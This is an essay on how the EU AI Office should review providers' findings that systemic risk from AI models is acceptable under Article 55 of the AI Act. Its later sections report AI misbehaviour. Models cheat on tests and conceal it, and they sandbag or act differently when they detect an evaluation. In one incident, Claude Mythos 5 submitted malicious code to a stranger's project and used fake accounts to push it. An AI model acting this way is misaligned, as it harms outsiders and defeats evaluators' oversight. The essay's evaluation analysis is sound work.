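**Companies need to know what the law requires.** A provider can plan for a duty to run certain tests and explain the results more easily than for a duty to satisfy officials' unstated risk tolerance. More cautious officials may also replace them before the next model is ready. The European Commission has promised signatories "more legal certainty" than companies that prove compliance in other ways. That promise would mean little if a signatory could follow every measure, explain every choice and still be found non-compliant because the AI Office preferred a lower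 risk tier.

The Commission could meet much of the concern about predictability by publishing its own view of acceptable risk in advance. Providers' need for predictability is therefore a reason to avoid surprising them, and only indirectly supports letting them decide what risk is acceptable.

### What the AI Office would check

A review of this kind could still be demanding. It would cover roughly the following:

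| Check | Example of a finding that would fail |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The provider never assessed loss of control, one of the four compulsory risks |
| Methods | Its testers made much less effort to draw out the model's abilities than is now standard |
| Safety margin | It added no margin, or cannot explain how it chose the figure |
| Consistency | Its Framework promised stronger safeguards at 60%, but it released a model at 63% without them |
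| Reasons | It concluded that the model gives novices little help, although its own study found a large effect |

The check on methods would probably catch the most problems. Signatories of the Code recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider could not defend an outdated test by showing that its Framework required it. Signatories must also assess whether their Framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment must list any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them, so the AI Office could start with the provider's own account.

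Checking the process may also mean testing the model, since a written report is poor evidence of how hard the testers tried. On this view, the AI Office would use its results to judge the quality of the provider's work. If an hour of ordinary prompting uncovered an ability that the provider had reported as absent, the AI Office would conclude that the provider's testing was inadequate and reject its finding that the risk is acceptable. It would not reject the finding merely because an equally reasonable method gave a slightly higher score.

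### Who holds the view

Few people, if any, seem to have defended this whole view in public. Industry has mostly argued about procedure. The Commission consulted on its draft rules for evaluations and fines from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, responded in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It asked the Commission to rely on documents first and to treat access to the model as a last resort. Where access was necessary, it preferred that the Commission use the same interface as customers rather than the model's weights or source code. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, stressed legal certainty, proportionality, confidentiality and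 due process.

Neither association argued that the AI Office must accept a provider's view of acceptable risk. But CCIA Europe's proposals would have moved the AI Office closer to doing so, because an authority that mostly reads documents can judge little except how well a provider has explained itself. Article 92 also only partly supports making access to models a last resort, because it sets no such condition for investigating systemic risks.

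The European Commission made some concessions on procedure. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks. The regulation the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 gives them 21 days and lets them submit observations against a proposed expert. The Commission kept the two provisions that matter most for a closer review, employee-level access and the power to have logging switched off. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for supporting the EU's capacity to scrutinise models.

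The scholars who developed the theory support only part of this view. They favour letting firms design their own risk processes, but they do not want regulators to accept the results without checking them. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a riskier tool, or one with a bad record, may need closer monitoring or even a regulator's approval of the firm's plan.

### The problem of lax criteria

The main objection is that a provider could pass this review by setting lax criteria and then following them. Suppose the provider in the earlier example had set its biological risk tier at 90% instead of 60%. A model that scored 80% would still pass, even with excellent tests and a generous safety margin, and the quality of the process would make the result look more respectable.

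Companies have a motive to do this. In 2025 CSET, citing assessments of the leading developers, reported that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk, and warned that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. Carey fears that the Act's reliance on providers may amount to self-regulation "under the guise of compliance". Coglianese and Lazer predict that whenever a regulator cannot evaluate a firm's planning, the firm will probably choose the plan that costs it least.

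They also show why a firm may prefer not to look for risks. In their example, a planning exercise has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. It has the same chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public and that the regulator would force the firm to carry out, at a cost of $2 million. On average the firm loses $100,000 by planning, before paying for the exercise, so it does better not to plan. An AI company that must delay a release if it finds a dangerous ability has the same reason not to search very hard. It can avoid finding that a risk is unacceptable by searching too little, as well as by setting lax criteria.

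Defenders of the view can reply that the AI Office also reviews the criteria. A signatory must justify how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable, so a company with a tier of 90% would have to explain why a model that scores 89% is safe to release. If the company's own study showed that novices made far more progress towards a pathogen with a model that scored 70%, the explanation would fail. The AI Office also sees every signatory's Framework, so it could ask why one company's tier was so much higher than the others'. The company would have to give a reason, and it might have a good one, such as an easier set of tasks.

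This reply works only if the AI Office has people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which found that US inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the expertise in microbiology to evaluate the plants' food safety plans. The Department of Agriculture also set its own limits for salmonella and *E. coli*, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail if its meat was contaminated.

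The reply is also weak when a provider openly accepts a great deal of risk. Suppose a provider wrote that its model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a major pandemic, and that the medical benefits justified this risk. Its methods could be sound and its reasoning consistent, and a reviewer limited to process and reasons would have no obvious ground to object. To reject the finding, the AI Office would have to judge that the risk was too high.

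A defender of this view could let the AI Office reject a finding on substance in extreme cases, where no reasonable provider would accept the risk. The Office could then reject a finding that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic is acceptable, or a tier of 90% that no competent biosecurity expert would defend. It would still have to accept a well-argued tier of 65% that its own scientists thought should be 60%.

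## The view that the Commission may decide acceptability for itself

On the opposing view, whether a systemic risk is acceptable is a question of public law that the Commission may decide for itself. It would read the provider's reasoning and use whatever it found persuasive, but it could reject the conclusion without finding a flaw in the reasoning. It could therefore reject even the well-argued tier of 65% if its scientists had good evidence that the danger began at 60%.

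Few people seem to have defended this view in full either. Its best support comes from the wording of the Act and from scholars who object to companies making political choices.

### The wording of the Act

Article 55(1) treats documenting a risk and reducing it as separate duties, so a provider could write a flawless Model Report about a model that remained very dangerous. The authority that enforces a duty normally decides whether someone has met it. For example, a labour inspector does not have to accept a builder's honest belief that the scaffolding is safe.

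But Article 55 sets no level for this reduction, although it requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The Act is more explicit about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5) requires their remaining risk to be acceptable, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A defender of the Commission could reply that Article 55 must imply some sufficient level, because a duty that any small reduction could satisfy would be nearly worthless. That is probably right, but it does not show that the Commission chooses the level.

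Article 55(2) supports this view a little more, because it has the Commission decide whether a company that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard has "adequate" means of compliance. The Code does not promise signatories that they will avoid such an open-ended assessment, although they could object that they joined partly for that reason.

The evaluation powers offer the best textual support for this view. In the European Commission's text of Article 92, investigating systemic risks is a ground for testing a model, separate from checking compliance. If the AI Office could judge only the provider's process, the power to check compliance would have been enough. The "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93(1)(b) requires is also about systemic risk, and it can arise even if the provider has made no mistake.

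Suppose a provider tested its model carefully with the best methods available, but a year later the AI Office uses a better method and finds that the model can guide novices through a dangerous procedure. It would make little sense for the Commission to leave the model alone because the provider had been diligent. Recital 162 of the AI Act supports this reading, although recitals guide interpretation and do not create powers. It states that the AI Office should be able to carry out "all necessary actions" to monitor how the Act works in practice.

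The same words also limit the Commission. Every model in this class poses some systemic risk by definition, so a "serious" concern must mean that the remaining risk is more than slightly too high. If the AI Office reached an adjusted score of 62% instead of 57% only because it preferred a larger safety margin, that would probably not be enough. The text therefore supports a fresh decision by the Commission where the danger is substantial, but it hardly gives the Commission a right to correct every finding it would have made differently.

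### The provider's conflict of interest

A provider profits from releasing a model, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes badly wrong. This can distort the decision to release even if the provider estimates the risk honestly.

Suppose a provider expects €500 million in profit from releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs €1 trillion. The expected harm is €1 billion. But if the provider is worth €100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most €100 million. On average the provider gains at least €400 million, while society as a whole loses €500 million unless the model's users gain at least that much.

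A check of the company's process would not catch a failure to count the harm to everyone else. Somebody has to count that harm, and the Commission is better placed than the company to do so because it does not share in the profit.

Conflicts of interest can also affect how a company measures risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose or adjust measurements to escape stricter rules. They write mainly about companies deciding whether their own AI systems are high-risk, but a provider that picks its own tests, tiers and margins has similar opportunities.

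The Commission has interests of its own. It promotes the EU's AI industry as well as supervising it, which could make it too lenient. It could also be too cautious, because officials are more likely to take the blame for a disaster than for a useful product that never reached the market. The provider's conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let it make the final decision, but a weaker reason to trust the Commission's judgment without close review by someone else.

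### The Meroni doctrine

Better incentives would not settle who has the authority to choose how much risk society should bear. EU law limits how far institutions can delegate such choices to outsiders. These limits go back to a scrap metal case, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958).

Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reconstructs the Meroni dispute from the Court's files. European steelmakers were short of scrap and had to import some at higher prices. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, set up a system to even out the cost. Companies paid a contribution based on the scrap they bought, and the system reimbursed importers for the price difference. Two private-law bodies in Brussels ran the system and set the contribution rate. When the Italian steel company Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to, and Meroni sued.

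The Court annulled the order. Its reasoning had five steps:

1. The High Authority had not explained how it arrived at the sum, so the Court could not review the order properly.
2. An institution cannot give away more power than it has. The High Authority would have had to give reasons and publish data if it had run the system itself, but it had not imposed those duties on the Brussels bodies.
3. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate a discretion wide enough to make policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own. The Court called this "an actual transfer of responsibility".
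4. The Treaty divides power between institutions partly to protect companies. Giving wide discretion to bodies outside the Treaty would make that protection ineffective.
5. Setting the contribution rate involved choices of economic policy, so the delegation was unlawful.

The people who made these choices also had a stake in them. Patrin writes that mostly large companies managed the association that set what nearly all the other companies had to pay. Meroni complained that the system favoured the large companies and could ruin smaller ones.

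The Court of Justice of the European Union has since applied the doctrine more flexibly. The United Kingdom challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the power was lawful because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. The version on Wired-Gov adds that ESMA had to review its measures at least every three months and that the Commission could specify the criteria further. Article 55 gives providers no comparable criteria for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

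### Palumbo's argument

Palumbo argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act delegate political discretion to private companies, and that EU constitutional law does not allow this. He combines *Meroni* with the case law on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the legislature itself must settle the essential elements of a law. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), for example, the Court held that only the legislature could give border guards at sea powers to seize ships and apprehend people, because those powers seriously interfered with fundamental rights.

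Palumbo concludes from these cases that a choice is political when it weighs conflicting interests and a court has no objective criteria for reviewing it. He thinks systemic risk management fits this description because the interests it protects, such as public security and "society as a whole", are vague and contested. Companies' choices also largely determine what the two laws achieve in practice. Palumbo (2026) adds in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that companies decide which systemic risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. The Code narrows that freedom for its signatories, who must find every identified risk acceptable before they release a model.

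Palumbo's last reason is that companies may reduce a risk by restricting other people's rights. This is clearest on online platforms, which may remove or hide lawful posts. He accepts that it is less evident for AI models, but notes that a chatbot can affect access to information much as a search engine does.

The argument is more convincing for harmful manipulation than for biological risk. People disagree about where persuasion ends and harmful manipulation begins, so a provider that draws the line is making a political choice. A provider that assesses biological risk still has to decide how much danger the model's benefits justify, but it does not have to decide what counts as harm, because everyone agrees that a pandemic would be bad.

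Whether the AI Act delegates anything to providers is also seriously in doubt. The Brussels bodies set a charge that other companies had to pay, whereas a provider judges its own product, its finding binds nobody else, and the Commission can intervene. Toy makers also have to judge whether their products are safe, and few people would call that a delegation of public power. Palumbo answers that product safety law protects interests that are easier to define and measure.

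Palumbo acknowledges that the EU courts have never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, so his answer is untested. He also cites judgments on platforms and online copyright in which the Court of Justice accepted that open wording may be necessary to keep pace with changing circumstances, or to let companies choose their own measures. The EU courts therefore seem unlikely to hold Article 55 invalid.

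### Stronger review, clearer legislation or both

Palumbo objects to companies making political choices, but he argues that these laws give the Commission political discretion too, and that the Treaties reserve such discretion for the legislature. Moving the decision from a provider to the Commission would therefore solve only part of the problem he identifies.

Letting the Commission decide acceptability for itself would still solve an important part of the problem. The Commission is a Treaty institution. It must give reasons for its decisions, companies can challenge those decisions in court, and the European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign. None of this applies to a provider's acceptance determination. According to Patrin, the Commission has relied on a strict reading of *Meroni* to limit the powers of EU agencies. It would therefore be awkward for the Commission to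 accept that an AI company may have more discretion than a public agency.

Banking law offers a model for stronger review. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, decides how to deal with failing banks. Patrin writes that, to comply with *Meroni*, legislators gave the Commission and the Council control over the Board's rescue and wind-down schemes. Under the rules reproduced on lagen.nu, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse a scheme or object to its "discretionary aspects". An AI law could similarly leave the technical analysis to the provider and require the Commission to approve the level of risk. The AI Act has no such step, and adding one would bring supervision close to licensing.

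However, EU law does not require political approval of every important decision. In *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a decision not to rescue or wind down a failing bank under the EU scheme. According to the Single Resolution Board, the Court confirmed that the Board may take such decisions without other institutions' endorsement and that this complies with *Meroni*.

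Clearer legislation would answer Palumbo's objection more directly. Parliament and the Council could list the harms that matter most, set criteria for how much risk may remain, and let the Commission fill in the details. The Act already does something similar for classification. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Commission can update the thresholds and benchmarks that determine which models pose systemic risk. The Commission has no equivalent power to set an acceptable level of that risk.

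Palumbo concedes that legislation may fail to keep up with changing circumstances and may expose decisions to political bias. The best remedy is probably for the legislature to set criteria and the Commission to apply them to each model. Until the legislature acts, the Commission's review is the main public check on a provider's view of acceptable risk.

Providers could also use Palumbo's argument against the Commission. If the Commission recalled a model because it considered the risk too high, the provider could argue that the legislature had no right to leave that decision to the Commission. The EU courts usually prefer to interpret a law in line with the Treaties rather than strike it down. They might do so here by letting the Commission act only when the risk is clearly excessive, which would leave providers more discretion in other cases.

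### What civil society has asked for

In its April 2026 submission, the Future of Life Institute supports strong powers for the Commission but does not address whose view of acceptable risk should prevail. It backs interim measures as a swift response to serious risk, in line with the precautionary principle, and asks for access to models both with and without their safeguards.

These requests would matter most if the Commission were forming its own view of a model's danger. The institute cites a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Evaluators who see only what customers see could miss such underperformance, and so could a reviewer who reads only the provider's report.

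The institute also wants to keep the Commission's evaluators independent. It notes that the European Medicines Agency checks experts' links to industry over the previous three years, while the draft AI rules cover 12 months. It proposes that evaluators have no current ties to any provider and wait 12 months after an appointment before working for one. Because qualified people are scarce, it would let experts come directly from AI companies until August 2028.

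It also recommends that the Commission publish summaries of its evaluations and let civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. Outsiders who cannot challenge a lenient decision in court could then at least see what the Commission had found and respond to it.

### The Commission's missing threshold

The Commission has not said how much risk is acceptable either, which is the weakest point in the case for the Commission. The figure of 10^25 FLOP determines which models face the extra duties, not how safe they must be. Palumbo noted in 2025 that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models did not explain what systemic risks are or how providers should assess and mitigate them. Gasiola and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the Commission's documents on the Act, from its impact assessment to its recent guidelines, contained no specific method for calculating risk. The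 Commission does not seem to have published an acceptable level of systemic risk since then.

Without a standard set in advance, providers cannot plan, and the Commission may treat similar models differently. The courts would also lack the objective criteria that *Meroni* calls for. The Commission could reply that competition law developed through individual decisions under similarly broad wording. But that took decades, and the first few AI companies to face a decision would learn the standard only after releasing their models.

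Several instruments could fill the gap:

| Instrument | Who would set the level | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Fairly quick to adopt and update | They do not bind providers or the courts |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Compliance brings a presumption of conformity | Private bodies would make a political choice |
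| Revised Code | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office runs | It could build on existing risk tiers | Companies can decline to sign |
| Amended Act | Parliament and the Council | It has the strongest democratic basis | It is slow to adopt and update |

Guidelines are the most practical first step. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines without reasons compatible with equal treatment. Publishing a level of acceptable risk in guidelines would therefore constrain the Commission as well as inform providers. Novelli and colleagues argued in 2024 that the Commission's guidelines on classifying AI by risk should set out methods for assessing it.

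Standards would be better suited to specifying how to measure risk, such as how to run an uplift study, than to setting the acceptable level of risk. If a standards body set that level, Palumbo's objection to private actors making political choices would apply again.

The Commission could define the published level by a set of laboratory tasks, a maximum score and a minimum safety margin, rather than by a probability. Nobody could show that a model met a limit of one catastrophe in a million years. If the Commission published a maximum score of 60% and a margin of ten points, a provider whose model scored 52% would know before release that it needed stronger safeguards. The provider could still argue that its model was safe for some other reason, and the Commission would have to explain why it had chosen 60%.

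## Rival test results and the burden of proof

A provider that never assessed a compulsory risk, or added no safety margin, would lose on either view. The two views lead to different outcomes when the provider and the AI Office have both tested the model competently and the AI Office's result is worse.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a provider measures cyber risk with 100 hard hacking tasks. A model that solves 20 reaches a risk tier that requires much stronger safeguards. The provider's model solves 12. The provider adds a safety margin of 5, gets 17, and finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office then runs the same tasks but puts more effort into elicitation, for example by giving the model better tools and more time, and the model solves 19.

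The AI Office's score of 19 is still below the tier, but adding the provider's own margin of 5 brings it to 24, which is above the tier. If the provider had obtained the same score, its own rules would have required the stronger safeguards.

Neither score is exact, because a different set of 100 tasks would probably have given a somewhat different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, from a method that captures the true success rate about 95 times in 100. If p is the share of tasks solved, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

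(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Tester | Tasks solved | 95% Wilson interval | Score plus margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 12 of 100 | 7.0 to 19.8 | 17 |
| AI Office | 19 of 100 | 12.5 to 27.8 | 24 |

The intervals overlap a great deal, so the provider could argue that the AI Office got its score by luck. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

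Because both sides used the same tasks, they can compare the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 12 tasks in the provider's run, and those 12 plus 7 more in the AI Office's run. All seven differences point the same way, which would happen only about 1 time in 64 if the two ways of testing were equally good. Now suppose the model solved 13 new tasks in the AI Office's run but failed 6 that it had solved in the provider's. A split at least that uneven would happen about 1 time in 6. The total scores are the same in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence that one way of testing is better.

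The AI Office can probably get the results it needs for this comparison. Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory must add a "sufficiently large number" of random samples to those in its Model Report if the AI Office asks.

The intervals also show that the provider's 5-point margin is too small to cover the chance variation from its choice of tasks, because the upper end of its interval is nearly 8 points above its score. The margin has to cover other uncertainties too. The provider could reply that its tier refers to these 100 tasks and not to hacking in general, but then it would have to explain why these tasks are a good guide to the danger.

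### Measurement, margin and tier

The provider and the AI Office may disagree about the measurement, the safety margin or the risk tier, and each disagreement needs a different kind of answer.

The dispute over the measurement is mainly a factual one about whether the model can solve about 19 of these tasks when tested properly, and a joint rerun could largely settle it. What counts as proper testing is less clear. The Code defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". The better measurement is 19 if a competent criminal group could build the tools that the AI Office used, but the provider can reasonably defend 12 if only a handful of specialists could build them.

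The dispute over the margin is methodological. The provider could argue that its 5-point margin allowed for weak elicitation, that the AI Office has now removed this weakness, and that adding 5 to 19 counts the same uncertainty twice. This argument has some merit. But adding even one point to 19 reaches the tier, so the provider would have to show that almost no uncertainty remained, including about its safeguards and how the model might improve, which would be very hard to do.

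The dispute over where the tier should lie concerns a value judgment that facts can inform. Researchers can study how much a model that solves 20 tasks would help real attackers, but neither their results nor another run of the benchmark can determine how much of that help is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies quotes xAI's framework of August 2025, in which xAI openly makes this trade-off, arguing that the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies.

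| Dispute | If the AI Office checks process and reasons only | If the Commission decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score 12 or 19? | 12 stands unless the provider's elicitation was inadequate or it ignores the new result | The AI Office uses the result it finds more reliable |
| Is a margin of 5 enough? | 5 stands if the provider can explain it in light of all the evidence | The Commission decides what margin is adequate |
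| Should the tier begin at 20? | 20 stands unless no reasonable provider would choose it | The Commission may choose a lower figure and explain why |

The two views might well lead to the same result in this example, because the AI Office does not need to challenge the tier. Under the Code, signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, and must use the information they gathered when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. A provider that kept its finding without addressing the score of 19 would therefore have followed a flawed process. The views would clearly differ if both sides accepted the score of 12 and the margin of 5, but the AI Office thought the tier should begin at 15.

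Levy and Perl's certification scheme could help keep disputes over measurement short. The authority that sets the acceptable failure rate also fixes the range of inputs in advance, and a retest on the same terms either confirms the certificate or defeats it. The AI Office's test in the example would not qualify because the Office changed the conditions. Levy and Perl also don't claim that their tools measure deliberate attacks, which account for most cyber risk. But the provider and the AI Office could still agree on the tools, the time limit and the scoring before either reran the tasks.

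### Who has to prove what

The provider has to justify its finding first, whether or not it has signed the Code. If it offers no real justification, the AI Office can object without test results of its own.

However, the provider does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, and this affects who bears the burden of proof later. In the pesticide case *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court explained that a company seeking approval for a substance must show that the substance meets the criteria. If the Commission reviews an approval before it expires, the Commission must show that the substance no longer meets them. An AI provider is closer to the company that already has approval, because its model is lawfully on the market and generally stays there during the dispute.

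The Commission will almost certainly have to prove any infringement it alleges. The Court of Justice held in *Baustahlgewebe v Commission* (1998), a competition case, that the Commission must produce evidence capable of proving the infringements it finds. In *Hüls v Commission* (1999), the Court applied the presumption of innocence to competition cases that can end in fines. Nothing in the AI Act points to a different rule. To impose a fine under Article 101, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

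However, the provider cannot ignore the AI Office's evidence. In *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence may require an explanation from the other, and that if none is given, the burden of proof may be met. Suppose the AI Office gives the provider its score of 19, with the tools and settings it used. The provider could explain the score by showing that the model had found some of the answers online. If it only repeats that its own score was 12, the Commission has probably proved that the true score is higher than 12.

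Even then, to prove an infringement, the Commission would have to show that the provider's work fell short of Article 55. If the AI Office used an elicitation technique that did not exist when the model was released, the provider's original test may have been adequate. The Commission could more easily fault the provider for how it responded to the new score.

The AI Act does not specify how convincing the Commission's evidence must be. In cartel cases, the EU courts look for precise and consistent evidence of what companies did. Merger cases are about the future, and in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023) the Court of Justice held that the Commission need only show that harm to competition is more likely than not. An AI case would probably involve both past facts about what the provider tested and knew, and a prediction about how dangerous its model is.

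When the harm is rare, "more likely than not" should apply to whether the risk exceeds the acceptable level. If the acceptable chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 1 in 10,000 a year, the Commission would have to show that the model's risk was probably higher than that. It could not sensibly have to show that an attack will probably happen.

### "Serious and substantiated concern"

The Commission does not have to prove an infringement before it requests mitigation measures. Under the European Commission's text of Article 93(1)(b), a "serious and substantiated concern" after an Article 92 evaluation is enough. The Act does not define the phrase, and no EU court has interpreted it. Other thresholds in EU law give some idea of how demanding it is:

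| Wording | Source | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| "reason to suspect" | AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel may alert the AI Office |
| "sufficient reason to consider" | AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority evaluates an AI system that may present a risk |
| "serious doubts" | Merger Regulation, Article 6 | The Commission opens an in-depth investigation |
| "serious and substantiated concern" | AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission requests mitigation measures |
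| "evident" that products are "likely to constitute a serious risk" | Regulation on genetically modified food and feed, Article 34 | The authorities take emergency measures against an authorised product |

The wording in the first three rows allows someone to raise an alarm or start an investigation. Article 93(1)(b) applies after the AI Office has investigated, and it lets the Commission impose burdens on a company, so it must require more than suspicion or doubt. But a concern is less than a finding, and the Act does not require the danger to be "evident".

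The Court of Justice interpreted the stricter wording on genetically modified food in *Monsanto* (2011), a case about France's suspension of a type of maize. It held that the authorities must use new evidence based on reliable scientific data to establish a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment. The requirement of reliable data would probably also apply to "substantiated", but the requirement of a clear danger fits "concern" less well.

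"Serious" seems to refer to the size of the danger. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, a product does not present a serious risk merely because higher levels of safety are feasible or safer products are available. By analogy, the AI Office could not rely only on a rival's model scoring 8 on the same tasks. It would have to explain what a model that scores 19 could do. Recital 164 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) refers to mitigation measures "in the case of identified systemic risks", so general unease about the model would not be enough.

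"Substantiated" seems to refer to the evidence. The Code requires providers' evaluations to be as accurate as the setting allows, to be informative about behaviour outside the test, and to give consistent results when repeated. These rules bind signatories, not the Commission, but the AI Office could hardly call its concern substantiated if its own evidence met a lower standard. It should also be able to explain why its result differs from the provider's.

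The example shows why it matters that the Act requires a concern rather than proof. Suppose someone starts with no view about how good the model is (a uniform prior). After seeing the AI Office's result of 19 tasks solved out of 100, they should put the chance that the true rate is 20% or more at about 44%. After seeing only the provider's result of 12 out of 100, they should put it at about 2%. The Commission could not use the AI Office's result alone to show that the model had probably reached the tier. But a 44% chance that a model has crossed a line meant to prevent major cyberattacks is surely a serious concern, even without considering how far uncertainty is itself a ground for precaution.

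The Commission could not request mitigation under point (b) on the basis of an alarming report from another country's testers, because the concern must come from an Article 92 evaluation. The AI Office could use such a report only to decide what to examine.

### Why competent testers disagree

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, but other problems, such as cheating, can raise its score. A model cheats when it completes a task by exploiting the test or its environment, so that it appears to have a skill it has not shown. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, every model it had tested for cheating by July 2026 attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

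Some of the 19 tasks the AI Office counted as solved could therefore be false successes. To check, the provider would need the full record of the test, which it may not have if the Commission required it to switch off logging. The AI Office would greatly strengthen its evidence by giving the provider that record with its preliminary findings.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and a model that behaves well only then will look safer than it is. In April 2026 UK AISI reported how often Anthropic's models continued sabotage that was already under way in a simulated task. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never. The institute urged caution about such results, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

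This problem affects a model's propensities more obviously than its capabilities. A model that solves a hacking task has shown that it can, provided it did not cheat, but one that refrains from attacking an outsider during a test might still attack one in real use. The Code lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" as a possible source of systemic risk, so a provider that ignored the problem would fail even a review limited to its process.

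### Two reports on Claude Mythos 5

There is no public case in which a provider and the AI Office have reported rival results. The nearest comparison comes from the UK, where a state body and a provider examined the same test of Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026 UK AISI tested the model on hacking exercises in simulated networks, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

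The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October that agree on most of what happened, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

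The institute's doubt rests on a further experiment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Their lower rates could therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

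The two organisations were unusually well placed to agree, because they shared their findings as they worked and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. This seems to have worked well for establishing what the model did, but it did not settle how the newer models would behave outside a test. A provider would have to answer that question before finding the risk from a new model acceptable.

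Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In September Anthropic had published tests based on a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. In its simulation of a faulty exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. The two figures for Mythos 5.1, about 30% in this simulation and 0.3% in the other, do not contradict each other, because the scenarios and the actions counted were different. But a provider with a limit of 10% would pass one test and fail the other, even though competent people produced both.

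Under the AI Act, a provider in Anthropic's position could argue that UK AISI's original test showed only how a model behaves in a flawed exercise. The Record reports that the institute itself said its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for some of the exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.

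The institute largely answered this objection in its later work. Six of the eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios, so Järviniemi and colleagues could show that the behaviour was not a quirk of one faulty exercise. The original incident would have justified serious concern, but the follow-up gave much stronger evidence for it. The AI Office would be wise to do similar follow-up work before it requests anything costly.

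The episode also gives a reason not to treat a provider's explanation as final. On 30 July Anthropic described its earlier incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but a regulator that had accepted the July account would have been relying on a mistaken explanation.

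### Whether the AI Office can do this work

The AI Office has stronger legal powers than UK AISI, which depends on companies' cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release. A provider cannot lawfully refuse the AI Office such access once its model is on the EU market. The Commission can also demand information about how companies train their models. Järviniemi and colleagues write that their evidence about causes is fairly indirect because they lack this information.

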